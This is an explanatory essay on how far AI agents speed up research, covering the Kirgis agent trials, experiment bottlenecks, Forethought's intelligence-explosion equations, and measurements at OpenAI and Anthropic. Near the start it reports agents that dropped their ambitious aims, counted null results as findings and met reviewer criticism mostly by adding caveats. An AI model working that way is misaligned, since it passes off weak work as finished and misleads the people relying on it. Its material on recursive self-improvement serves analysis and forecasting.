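Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a harder kind of research, where they also had to decide what would count as an answer. The agents were given the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

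Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Claude Opus 4.8, further credit for GPUs and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but then tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the lack of an effect as a finding. Small tests can easily miss a real effect, so their negative results may mean very little. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Time was not the main obstacle, since they finished with hours to spare. They also left more than half their model budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

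Criticism didn't help much either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, where a researcher might have collected better data or started again. The agents also forgot instructions as the work went on, and both final papers exceeded the conference's length limits.

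Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. Two projects are still a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models may do better. But METR found in November that none of the AI evaluations designed by models was useful, which suggests that the problem remains.

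Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a much larger experiment that found a similar weakness. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents each led a study on a theme that people had chosen, mostly in AI research. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Without human direction, the agents tended to make small changes to existing benchmarks and use small open models. Such experiments are the quickest to finish and the easiest to score, so a large team of agents may produce many results without making much progress on a difficult question.

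### How the length of a test sets the pace

When each test depends on the result of the last, the total time is roughly

T = R × (time to think + time to test and score)

where R is the number of rounds. The table assumes 20 rounds, with a person who needs a day to think in each round and an agent that needs ten minutes. Both run one test at a time and choose equally well.

| Time to test and score | Person's total | Agent's total | Speed-up |
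|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 days | 13 hours | 37 |
| 1 day | 40 days | 20 days | 2 |
| 2 weeks | 300 days | 280 days | 1.07 |
| 6 months | 10.1 years | 10.0 years | 1.01 |

The agent thinks 144 times as fast in every row, but its advantage nearly disappears once a test takes two weeks. Chen's experiment is close to the top row. The gene therapy experiment is further down because its result depends on how a living mouse responds over time.

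Running tests in parallel saves time if it reduces the number of rounds. Biohub's scientists had 92 nanobody designs to test, and they could test each one without knowing the results for the others. If a test takes two weeks, testing them one after another would take three and a half years, while a laboratory with enough equipment could test them all in two weeks. But if the scientists want to improve the best design and test it again, they have to wait another two weeks, however many designs they tested in the first round.

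The score also has to come soon enough to guide the next step. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could run programs and see the output within minutes, but they couldn't tell from the output whether the question was worth pursuing or whether the evidence would convince an expert. Expert judgment came only at the end, and when it comes that late, a team that thinks faster can do more work on a bad question or with weak evidence before anybody notices.

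### When thinking can replace an experiment

A model that thinks better can reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing more informative ones. Owkin, a company that uses AI in drug research, tested this with a search for genes that visibly change cells when researchers disable them. AI agents chose which genes to test, saw the results and chose again. According to Owkin's *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab*, the agents found 166–185% more of these genes than random selection did. A laboratory choosing genes at random would need about 2.7 to 2.9 times as many tests to find the same number.

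The agents still needed experimental results. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), an Owkin paper based on 800 repeated trials of such a search, compared agents that saw the results with agents that relied only on their training. Seeing the results raised the number of discoveries by 53.4%. If the figures from both sources apply to the same set-up, agents using only prior knowledge found about 1.7 to 1.9 times as many genes as chance would, and feedback accounted for the rest of the gain.

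A simulation can also replace some experiments. Stanford's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images. Researchers trained it on more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films. It can predict how tens of thousands of neurons will respond to new images and videos. Scientists can try many ideas on the model and test only the most promising in a real brain. The simulation saves time only after somebody has recorded the data, and its predictions become less reliable as experiments differ more from the conditions in which the data was recorded. A model trained on healthy mice watching films gives little basis for predicting what a new drug would do.

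Reusing data lets one experiment help answer many questions. People have downloaded the mouse-brain atlas over 40,000 times, and each new analysis avoids more animal experiments. In machine learning, a small experiment can replace a large one if its result holds at the larger scale. Chen and colleagues tested this by using agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a far larger model than those in the main experiment. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten kinds of behaviour. This supports using small experiments for these problems, but methods for other problems might work only in small models.

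None of these methods can decide between two explanations that fit all the existing data but predict different results in an experiment nobody has done. For the DCTN1 lead, for example, the atlas shows that disrupting the gene makes some cholesterol-producing genes more active, but not where the cholesterol is inside the neuron. The cholesterol might be in the wrong place, as the agents suggested, or the cell might be making more of it for another reason. An agent can propose a measurement that would decide between these explanations and work out what each predicts, but a laboratory has to make the measurement.

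## How much could this speed up AI research itself?

Speeding up AI research affects the pace of change more than speeding up other fields because AI research produces models that are better at doing AI research. A laboratory that finds next year's training methods today gets next year's models early and can use them to look for the methods after that. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has already nearly doubled. How much further it could rise depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how much researchers can do without more chips for experiments.

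### The research-effort model

Most forecasts use an equation that economists developed to describe growth from new ideas. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study from the research group Forethought, apply it to AI software. By software they mean everything except extra computing power: algorithms, training data, scaffolds and so on. Their equation can be written as

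growth rate of software = constant × R^λ / S^β

S is the level of software, R is research effort, λ is the parallelisation exponent, and β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as software gets better.

While people do the research, better software doesn't add researchers, so a laboratory has to keep hiring to maintain the pace. Once agents do the research, better software lets the same chips run more agents, or more capable ones. If only labour mattered, doubling S would double R. The numerator would grow by a factor of 2^λ and the denominator by a factor of 2^β, so progress would accelerate if λ were larger than β.

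Experiments also need chips. If labour has a weight of α in research effort and chips have the rest, doubling the labour raises the top of the fraction by only 2^(λα). Davidson and Houlden summarise the balance as

r = λα / β

Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1, though even then the first few may come very quickly.

An earlier Forethought study, Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated the strength of this loop from historical data. If the number of researchers doubles every 12 months and software efficiency every eight, for example, each doubling of research effort produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency, so r is 1.5. For language models, Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training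 and about four for running a model. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

The rate of improvement varies a lot between fields. Efficiency in image recognition took about 15 months to double, while a broad survey of algorithms found that nearly half of the classes had hardly improved in decades. The number of researchers is also an incomplete measure of effort, because laboratories had more chips every year, and those chips account for some of the improvement in software.

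Davidson and Houlden adjust for the chips and for agents becoming more capable as well as more numerous. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they think progress is about 60% likely to accelerate after agents take over the research.

An r of 1.2 produces only mild acceleration. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, software is a thousand times better but is improving only 1.4 times as fast as at the start. Even with an r of 3.6, it would improve only about 4.5 times as fast. Much of the speed in these forecasts therefore comes from the initial jump, when agents replace people.

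### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

To estimate that jump, Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that can replace every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI researchers. The speed is realistic, because at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute for human thought, it works out to 50 tokens a second, not much faster than an ordinary commercial service. But no laboratory has a system that can do everything its researchers do.

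Thirty copies at 30 times the speed supply 900 times as much labour. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5 again, software would improve about 7.7 times as fast (900^0.3). Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for the initial speed-up is 8, with a range of 2 to 32, based partly on surveys of AI researchers.

The equation treats copies and speed as interchangeable, but only copies get in each other's way. If the loss applied to the 30 copies and not to the thirtyfold speed, the same inputs would give a speed-up of about 15. A lab would then do better with fewer, faster agents, if it could get them without losing too much throughput.

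From this starting point, the simulation lets software improve while the number of chips stays fixed. Because no algorithm can be infinitely efficient, the simulation also sets a ceiling on improvement and lowers r steadily as software approaches it. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between a millionfold and a 10^16-fold improvement. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and admit that the rest of their estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

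| AI progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that about half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. With no new chips, all the progress would have to come from software, so making three years of progress in one year would require software to improve six times as fast as before. Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless researchers find a fundamentally different way of building AI.

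Other forecasters expect more. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* amounts to roughly six years of progress in eight months, and they give about a 20% chance of something faster. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that the loop would improve software more than tenfold.

The Forethought scenario assumes that nobody stops to understand what the agents have built, check its safety or take legal advice. Any such pause would slow progress. The scenario also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would speed progress up.

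### When chips run short

Davidson and Houlden's equation lets labour make up for a shortage of chips without limit. With enough brilliant researchers, a laboratory could reach any speed while running no more experiments than today. A more general formula allows for a limit:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research effort, L is labour and C is compute for experiments, with today's level of each set to 1. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes L^α × C^(1−α), which Davidson and Houlden use. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits research effort.

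When L grows without limit and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, leaving (1−α)^(1/ρ) × C. With α = 0.5, that equals 4C if ρ is −0.5 and 32C if ρ is −0.2. Unlimited labour would then produce at most 4 or 32 times today's research effort, respectively. The table also covers smaller increases in labour.

| Labour, compared with today | Research effort, ρ = −0.5 | Research effort, ρ = −0.2 | Research effort, ρ = 0 |
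|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 900 times | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | no limit |

Software progress speeds up by less than this, because λ still applies. With λ = 0.6, the limits of 4 and 32 become 2.3 and 8.

With ten times the labour, the three values of ρ give similar results. They diverge only at amounts of labour no laboratory has ever had, so ρ is very hard to estimate from past data. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025, using 2014–2024 data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version they counted all research compute alike and found that labour was a good substitute for it, with ρ above zero. In the other they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which makes a full-scale experiment need more compute every year, and found that labour and compute were complements,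 with ρ below zero.

The two versions use the same companies but lead to opposite conclusions because they differ on whether a small experiment can replace a large one. Chen and colleagues' alignment results support the first version, at least for that kind of problem.

Eth and Davidson argue that the shortage of computing power would ease as software improved, because more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Agents could also find bugs before a run starts, or stop a hopeless run early. These savings are limited if the experiments that matter always have to be run at the scale of the newest model.

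There is some evidence that chips are already scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company restricted work on its Astra model in August because of the model's hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work the report analysed fell by 59%. Researchers evidently had other uses for the freed chips, since they moved other models onto them, making up about 85% of the drop.

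### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress, proposed a thought experiment in 2025 to test people's intuitions about this bottleneck. In it, an ordinary AI company has a year to do research, while a "slow corporation" gets the same total amount of computing for experiments but must use it all within a week. The slow corporation's researchers barely have time to look at one set of results before they must commit the rest of their computing. Most people would expect it to achieve far less than the ordinary company.

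Now suppose an automated company gets the same total computing, but its researchers have the equivalent of 50 years to think about how to use it. (In the original version, the slow company also has fewer and weaker researchers, and the automated one has more and better ones.) Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects the slow company to do very badly should expect the automated one to do very well. Otherwise, today's mix of people and chips would have to happen to be at the point where more thinking stops helping.

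The formula shows that this doesn't quite follow. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the slow company, with a fiftieth of the labour, gets a sixteenth as much research done, while the automated company, with 50 times the labour, gets only three times as much done. With ρ = −0.2, the slow company gets a tenth as much done and the automated one five times as much. These differences don't require a coincidence, because the curve bends gradually.

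The thought experiment counts against the view that chips are the only constraint on AI research, because if they were, a week of research would be nearly as good as a year.

### The time for one trip round the loop

A laboratory also has to train each new model before it can use it for research, and training can take months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to develop one model and use it to develop the next the generation time, and thinks forecasters have neglected it. In some economic models, AI capability reaches infinity on a definite date, but Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

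Suppose researchers need 12 months to design the first new model, and each model halves the time needed to design the next. The design work would never take more than 24 months in total, however many models the laboratory built. But if each model also takes three months to train, ten models would take four and a half years. After the first few, the laboratory would finish one about every three months, and faster thinking would hardly shorten that interval because training takes up most of it.

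Progress could still be very fast if each of those models were much better than the last. Ord identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. A lab can also shorten training by accepting a smaller improvement each time, or by updating an existing model instead of starting again. When Davidson and Houlden changed their simulation so that some of the gains from better software went into faster training, their broad conclusions held.

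### What agents do at OpenAI

Companies have started to measure how much of this research is already done by agents. On 18 November, OpenAI published an update, also called *Research acceleration*, with the figures behind the rise from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours. Its agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. The table combines OpenAI's summary with details from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

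| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

The tasks agents do badly may matter more than their average performance. If people still have to do a fifth of a project at their own speed, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at fivefold, even if agents do the rest instantly. OpenAI warns in its September report that the tasks agents can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time. At the time, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

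The agents' workload has grown even faster than their success rate. At OpenAI's list prices for outside customers, the median researcher used about $1,500 worth of agents a day in September and $2,400 in October, while use by the researcher at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Thirty copies running around the clock, as in the Forethought scenario, would amount to 90 agent days per calendar day.

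OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, those two losses are equally bad if labour has a weight of about 0.41, and either would cut research effort by about 19%. Having the agents would then raise it by about 23%. This estimate is very rough, because people aren't good at answering hypothetical questions, but it is far below what one might infer from the growth in usage.

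Most of the important ideas still come from people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with all the ideas they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said their main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Those working on later training and on safety still credited people with all their central ideas. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

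### Far more tokens, a few more experiments

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the agent output of a typical research employee at OpenAI, measured in tokens, rose 124-fold between December 2025 and the September report. Naam compares this with the number of experiments per researcher, which rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

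Naam's comparison makes agents look less useful than they are. Researchers hardly used agents in December, so the 124-fold rise starts from a very small number. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour. If a day of agent work were worth a day of human work, total labour would have risen about fourfold, and the power would be about 0.3. A day of agent work is probably worth less, which would make the power higher still.

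The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, because agents may help people run better experiments as well as more of them, and the supply of chips limits how many they can run. That supply grew during the same period, so the increase in experiments isn't all due to agents.

The quality of OpenAI's models has risen only slightly faster than the industry's. On the company's internal index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index for the industry has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the difference may mean little. Agents also did relatively little work before the summer of 2026, so an average since August 2025 would hide most of any recent acceleration.

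Benchmarks can become too easy, and companies can train for them. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has therefore suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity gives a steady scale over time, though better text prediction doesn't translate directly into better research.

### Has the pace at Anthropic doubled?

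The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, METR estimated a 1.9-fold rise in pace since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR settled on roughly a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. That would make the speed-up from AI about 1.7-fold.

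In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains how the estimates have changed. The document published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. One could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no general change of pace.

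METR also lists reasons the figure may be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, where models improve fastest, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he defended the company's redactions, arguing that details of what caused the speed-up would help others go faster.

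Anthropic employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

But the two figures are compatible. If labour did rise twelvefold with the same chips, the formula with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 predicts software progress 1.7 times as fast at ρ = −0.5, 1.9 times at ρ = −0.2 and 2.1 times at ρ = 0. All three are within METR's range, so a doubling of the pace is very weak evidence about how severe the compute bottleneck will become.

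METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the study and say they aren't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind it. METR says Anthropic's research currently advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, and fully autonomous work contributes little.

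### From twice as fast to ten times as fast

Experts were already divided before these measurements. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes one group that expected full automation and rapid acceleration, and another that saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The second view is harder to hold if METR is right, but a twofold speed-up is also far less than a tenfold one.

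In a September 2026 paper, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others argue that automation could bring a much larger acceleration, compressing years of AI progress into months or less, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports. Their coauthors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, both writing in a personal capacity. A few thousand people now develop the leading models, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Chan and colleagues also accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could prevent this acceleration.

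The speedup depends heavily on how much the added researchers would achieve. According to Naam, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast at a given level of software. This implies an exponent of about 1.4, so two researchers would achieve more than twice as much as one. Ord estimates that the exponent, λ, is 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of agents. With a thousand times the labour, an exponent of 1.4 would make progress about 14,000 times as fast, while an exponent of 0.6 would make it only about 60 times as fast. "Effective" labour may include better researchers as well as more of them, which would justify a higher exponent than copying one model does, but an assumption this favourable still needs evidence from real research teams.

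Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a September article, estimating that the software loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If he measures strength the same way as Forethought's r, that would put r between 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 1.2. AI could still speed up research a good deal, but each doubling of software would take longer than the last unless laboratories kept adding chips. He calls the estimate tentative, and it predates METR's report.

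Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method for training chatbots, saw METR's report as a reason to expect faster progress. In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he stressed that the pace seems to have doubled despite diminishing returns and limited compute. thezvi quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano also thinks ten years of AI progress could happen in one year.

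Christiano's other main argument is a comparison with mathematics. He thinks AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the field had in the previous decade, and that machine learning could be next. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* reports that he considers machine learning similar to mathematics but "messier" and more limited by compute. He expects the money and attention going into automated AI research to help make up for these disadvantages.

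The comparison works best for parts of AI research that resemble proofs, such as finding a faster way to carry out a known calculation. It works less well for deciding which training method to try at full scale, because that takes judgment. The accompanying essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked this kind of judgment.

Noam Brown expects a smaller speed-up than Christiano. He considers a threefold speed-up of AI research possible but doesn't think a hundredfold one is near. Waiting for chips and people could take up at most 1% of a project's original time if the project is to run a hundred times as fast, but up to a third if it is to run three times as fast.

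Part of the recent acceleration may also come from spending that can't keep growing at this rate. At list prices, the value of the agents that OpenAI's median researcher used rose by 62% in October. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, better software increases the number of agents that the same chips can run by only about 12% a month. OpenAI must have got most of the extra labour by giving its agents more chips. In the research-effort model, adding chips is a boost from outside the loop. It can double the pace of progress whether r is above or below 1, but the pace would stop rising when the laboratory ran out of chips to add, unless the loop was by then strong enough to keep it rising.

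## How soon would faster research change the world outside the laboratory?

A new way to break into computers can do damage on the day somebody finds it. Even if all the thinking behind a new drug took no time, the drug would probably still take seven to nine years to reach patients, unless its trials also became shorter. Software can change almost as fast as people can write it, but AI has increased the amount of code far more than the number of programs developers release.

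### From a finding to its effect

A finding usually has to pass through up to six steps before it affects the public, and faster thinking shortens only part of each step.

| Step | What faster thinking can shorten | What takes time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Reading the argument, repeating the analysis | Getting experts to look at it and trust it |
| Replication | Planning the second experiment | Running it in another laboratory |
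| Engineering | Designing a product | Building and testing prototypes |
| Approval | Writing and reading the application | Safety trials, inspections, public consultation |
| Production | Planning the factory and its suppliers | Construction, equipment, training staff |
| Adoption | Working out how to use the product | Budgets, contracts, habits |

Few findings need all six steps. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts mostly need checking, while a drug lead from the 32-minute gene study would still have to go through every step. The steps can also overlap. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies made vaccine doses before regulators had approved them, so production didn't add to the wait.

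Part of the work of approval and adoption is thinking, but particular people have to do it. A model could read a drug application in minutes, but the law makes a regulator responsible for the decision. How much AI can shorten these steps therefore depends on how much of the decision people are willing to hand over to it.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, describes three kinds of obstacles that intelligence alone doesn't remove: experiments, infrastructure and verification. A researcher may have to collect samples from the ocean floor, build a factory to test an idea at full scale, or get a safety certificate for an aircraft. If a project faces all three kinds, removing one still leaves it held up by the others.

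### Drug development without the thinking time

Drug companies have recorded how long each stage of their work takes. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published typical figures in *How to improve R&D productivity*.

| Stage | Years | Share of projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Turning one into a promising lead | 1.5 | 75% |
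| Improving the lead | 2.0 | 85% |
| Safety tests in animals and cells | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I trial (safety and dose in people) | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II trial (first signs that it works) | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III trial (proof in many patients) | 2.5 | 70% |
| Application, review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

The stages of developing a drug add up to 13.5 years. Most of the thinking happens in the first three, which take 4.5 years. If AI cut those to nothing, nine years would remain and the drug would arrive 1.5 times as fast. If the last stage also took no time, 7.5 years would remain and the drug would arrive 1.8 times as fast.

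Both estimates overstate how much time AI would save, because chemists spend much of the first 4.5 years making and testing compounds. If only half of that time is spent thinking, eliminating it would still leave more than 11 years.

These limits apply to a single drug. AI could also supply ten times as many good candidates, and if hospitals could find enough patients and staff to test them all at once, ten times as many drugs might reach the market each year. But the first would arrive no sooner, so patients could see almost no change for most of a decade, even if medicine improved much faster in the long run.

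### How better drugs could shorten the trials

AI can also reduce the time spent on trials by supplying better drugs to test. At the success rates in the table, about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. If a company tested one candidate at a time, and each failure took a full phase to detect, it would need about 30 years of trials on average to get one approval. Doubling the success rate in Phase II, from 34% to 68%, would cut that to about 18 years. Companies test many candidates side by side, so the saving would be largest for diseases where researchers have few good ideas and have to start over after each failure.

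In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large trials to tell whether it does more good than harm.

A standard rule of thumb shows how much a stronger drug would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a simple trial needs roughly

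n = 16 / d²

patients in each of its two groups, where d is the size of the effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and one four times as strong needs 25. If hospitals can recruit 40 patients a month, recruitment takes 20 months for the weak drug and about five weeks for the strong one. If doctors then have to follow each patient for a year, the trials take 32 months and just over 13.

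Even a very good drug needs the full year of follow-up. A small trial also provides little evidence about rare harms. Researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand.

COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly an effective product can reach the public. Amodei notes that regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. For drugs that work very well, he expects about a year from start to finish. But the vaccine trials had two unusual advantages. The virus was spreading so fast that a difference in infections between the vaccine and placebo groups soon appeared, and governments paid companies to take risks. A drug against ageing would have neither advantage, and its benefits might take decades to appear.

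Amodei's answer to that problem is a better measure of ageing, such as a blood test that predicts how long somebody will live. Researchers could then see within months whether a drug helped. But they would first have to show that a change in the test result means a longer life, and for a new kind of drug this could itself take a long study.

### Which fields would change first

Results take effect fastest when the people who find them can also use them. A laboratory that discovers a better training method can use it in its next training run without asking anyone's permission. A company that runs an online service can install a faster algorithm overnight. This is one reason AI research may be among the first fields to change as research gets faster.

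Computer security moves just as fast, but attackers have an advantage. In a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. A defender who finds the same flaw has to write a fix, test it and persuade every user to install it. Hospitals and factories often run old software for years because they can't easily switch their machines off. Faster discovery could therefore make computers less safe for a while, even if attackers and defenders find the same flaws on the same day.

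Medicine, materials and infrastructure are much slower. A better battery material has to survive months of charging and discharging before a carmaker will use it, and the carmaker then needs a factory that can produce it. A new power line needs land, permits and construction crews. An improved design can make these steps cheaper or simpler, but it usually can't remove them.

Within a field, some results also reach practice sooner than others. A better way to schedule surgeries can help a hospital within a month because it needs no new drug or machine. A new use for an approved drug takes longer because doctors still need evidence that it works for the new disease, but it takes less time than a new drug because they already know its side effects.

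### Code piles up in front of reviewers

Software is the best place to see what happens when one step of a process speeds up, because companies keep detailed records of every change. A developer normally proposes changes in a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before they become part of the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use AI tools with no token limit.

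The company reached the target after ten months, with monthly pull requests per active developer rising from about 21 to 44. The developers who used AI also improved relative to colleagues who didn't. Their output rose by only about 12% when they started, then kept growing as they used the tools more. After removing changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

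The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so about nine times as many went without any human review. The share that received a review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The number of these more careful reviews still rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so people evidently couldn't review carefully any faster than before.

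The company closed the gap with AI reviewers, which covered 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% at the end. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures of quality can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain later. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the main program.

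He and colleagues treat the case as close to the best a company could hope for. Even there, the gain was 44% in newer parts of the code and only about 12% in parts from before 2022, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer while pull requests rose 1.7-fold, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

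Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests that agents wrote in popular projects, though somebody may have read them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests about eight percentage points less often than other pull requests. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of code, including code with no trace of AI.

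### From written code to software that people use

Even reviewed code doesn't help anybody until a developer releases it and people use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gains from AI carry through to release and use. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

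| Measure of output | Level after adopting the tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
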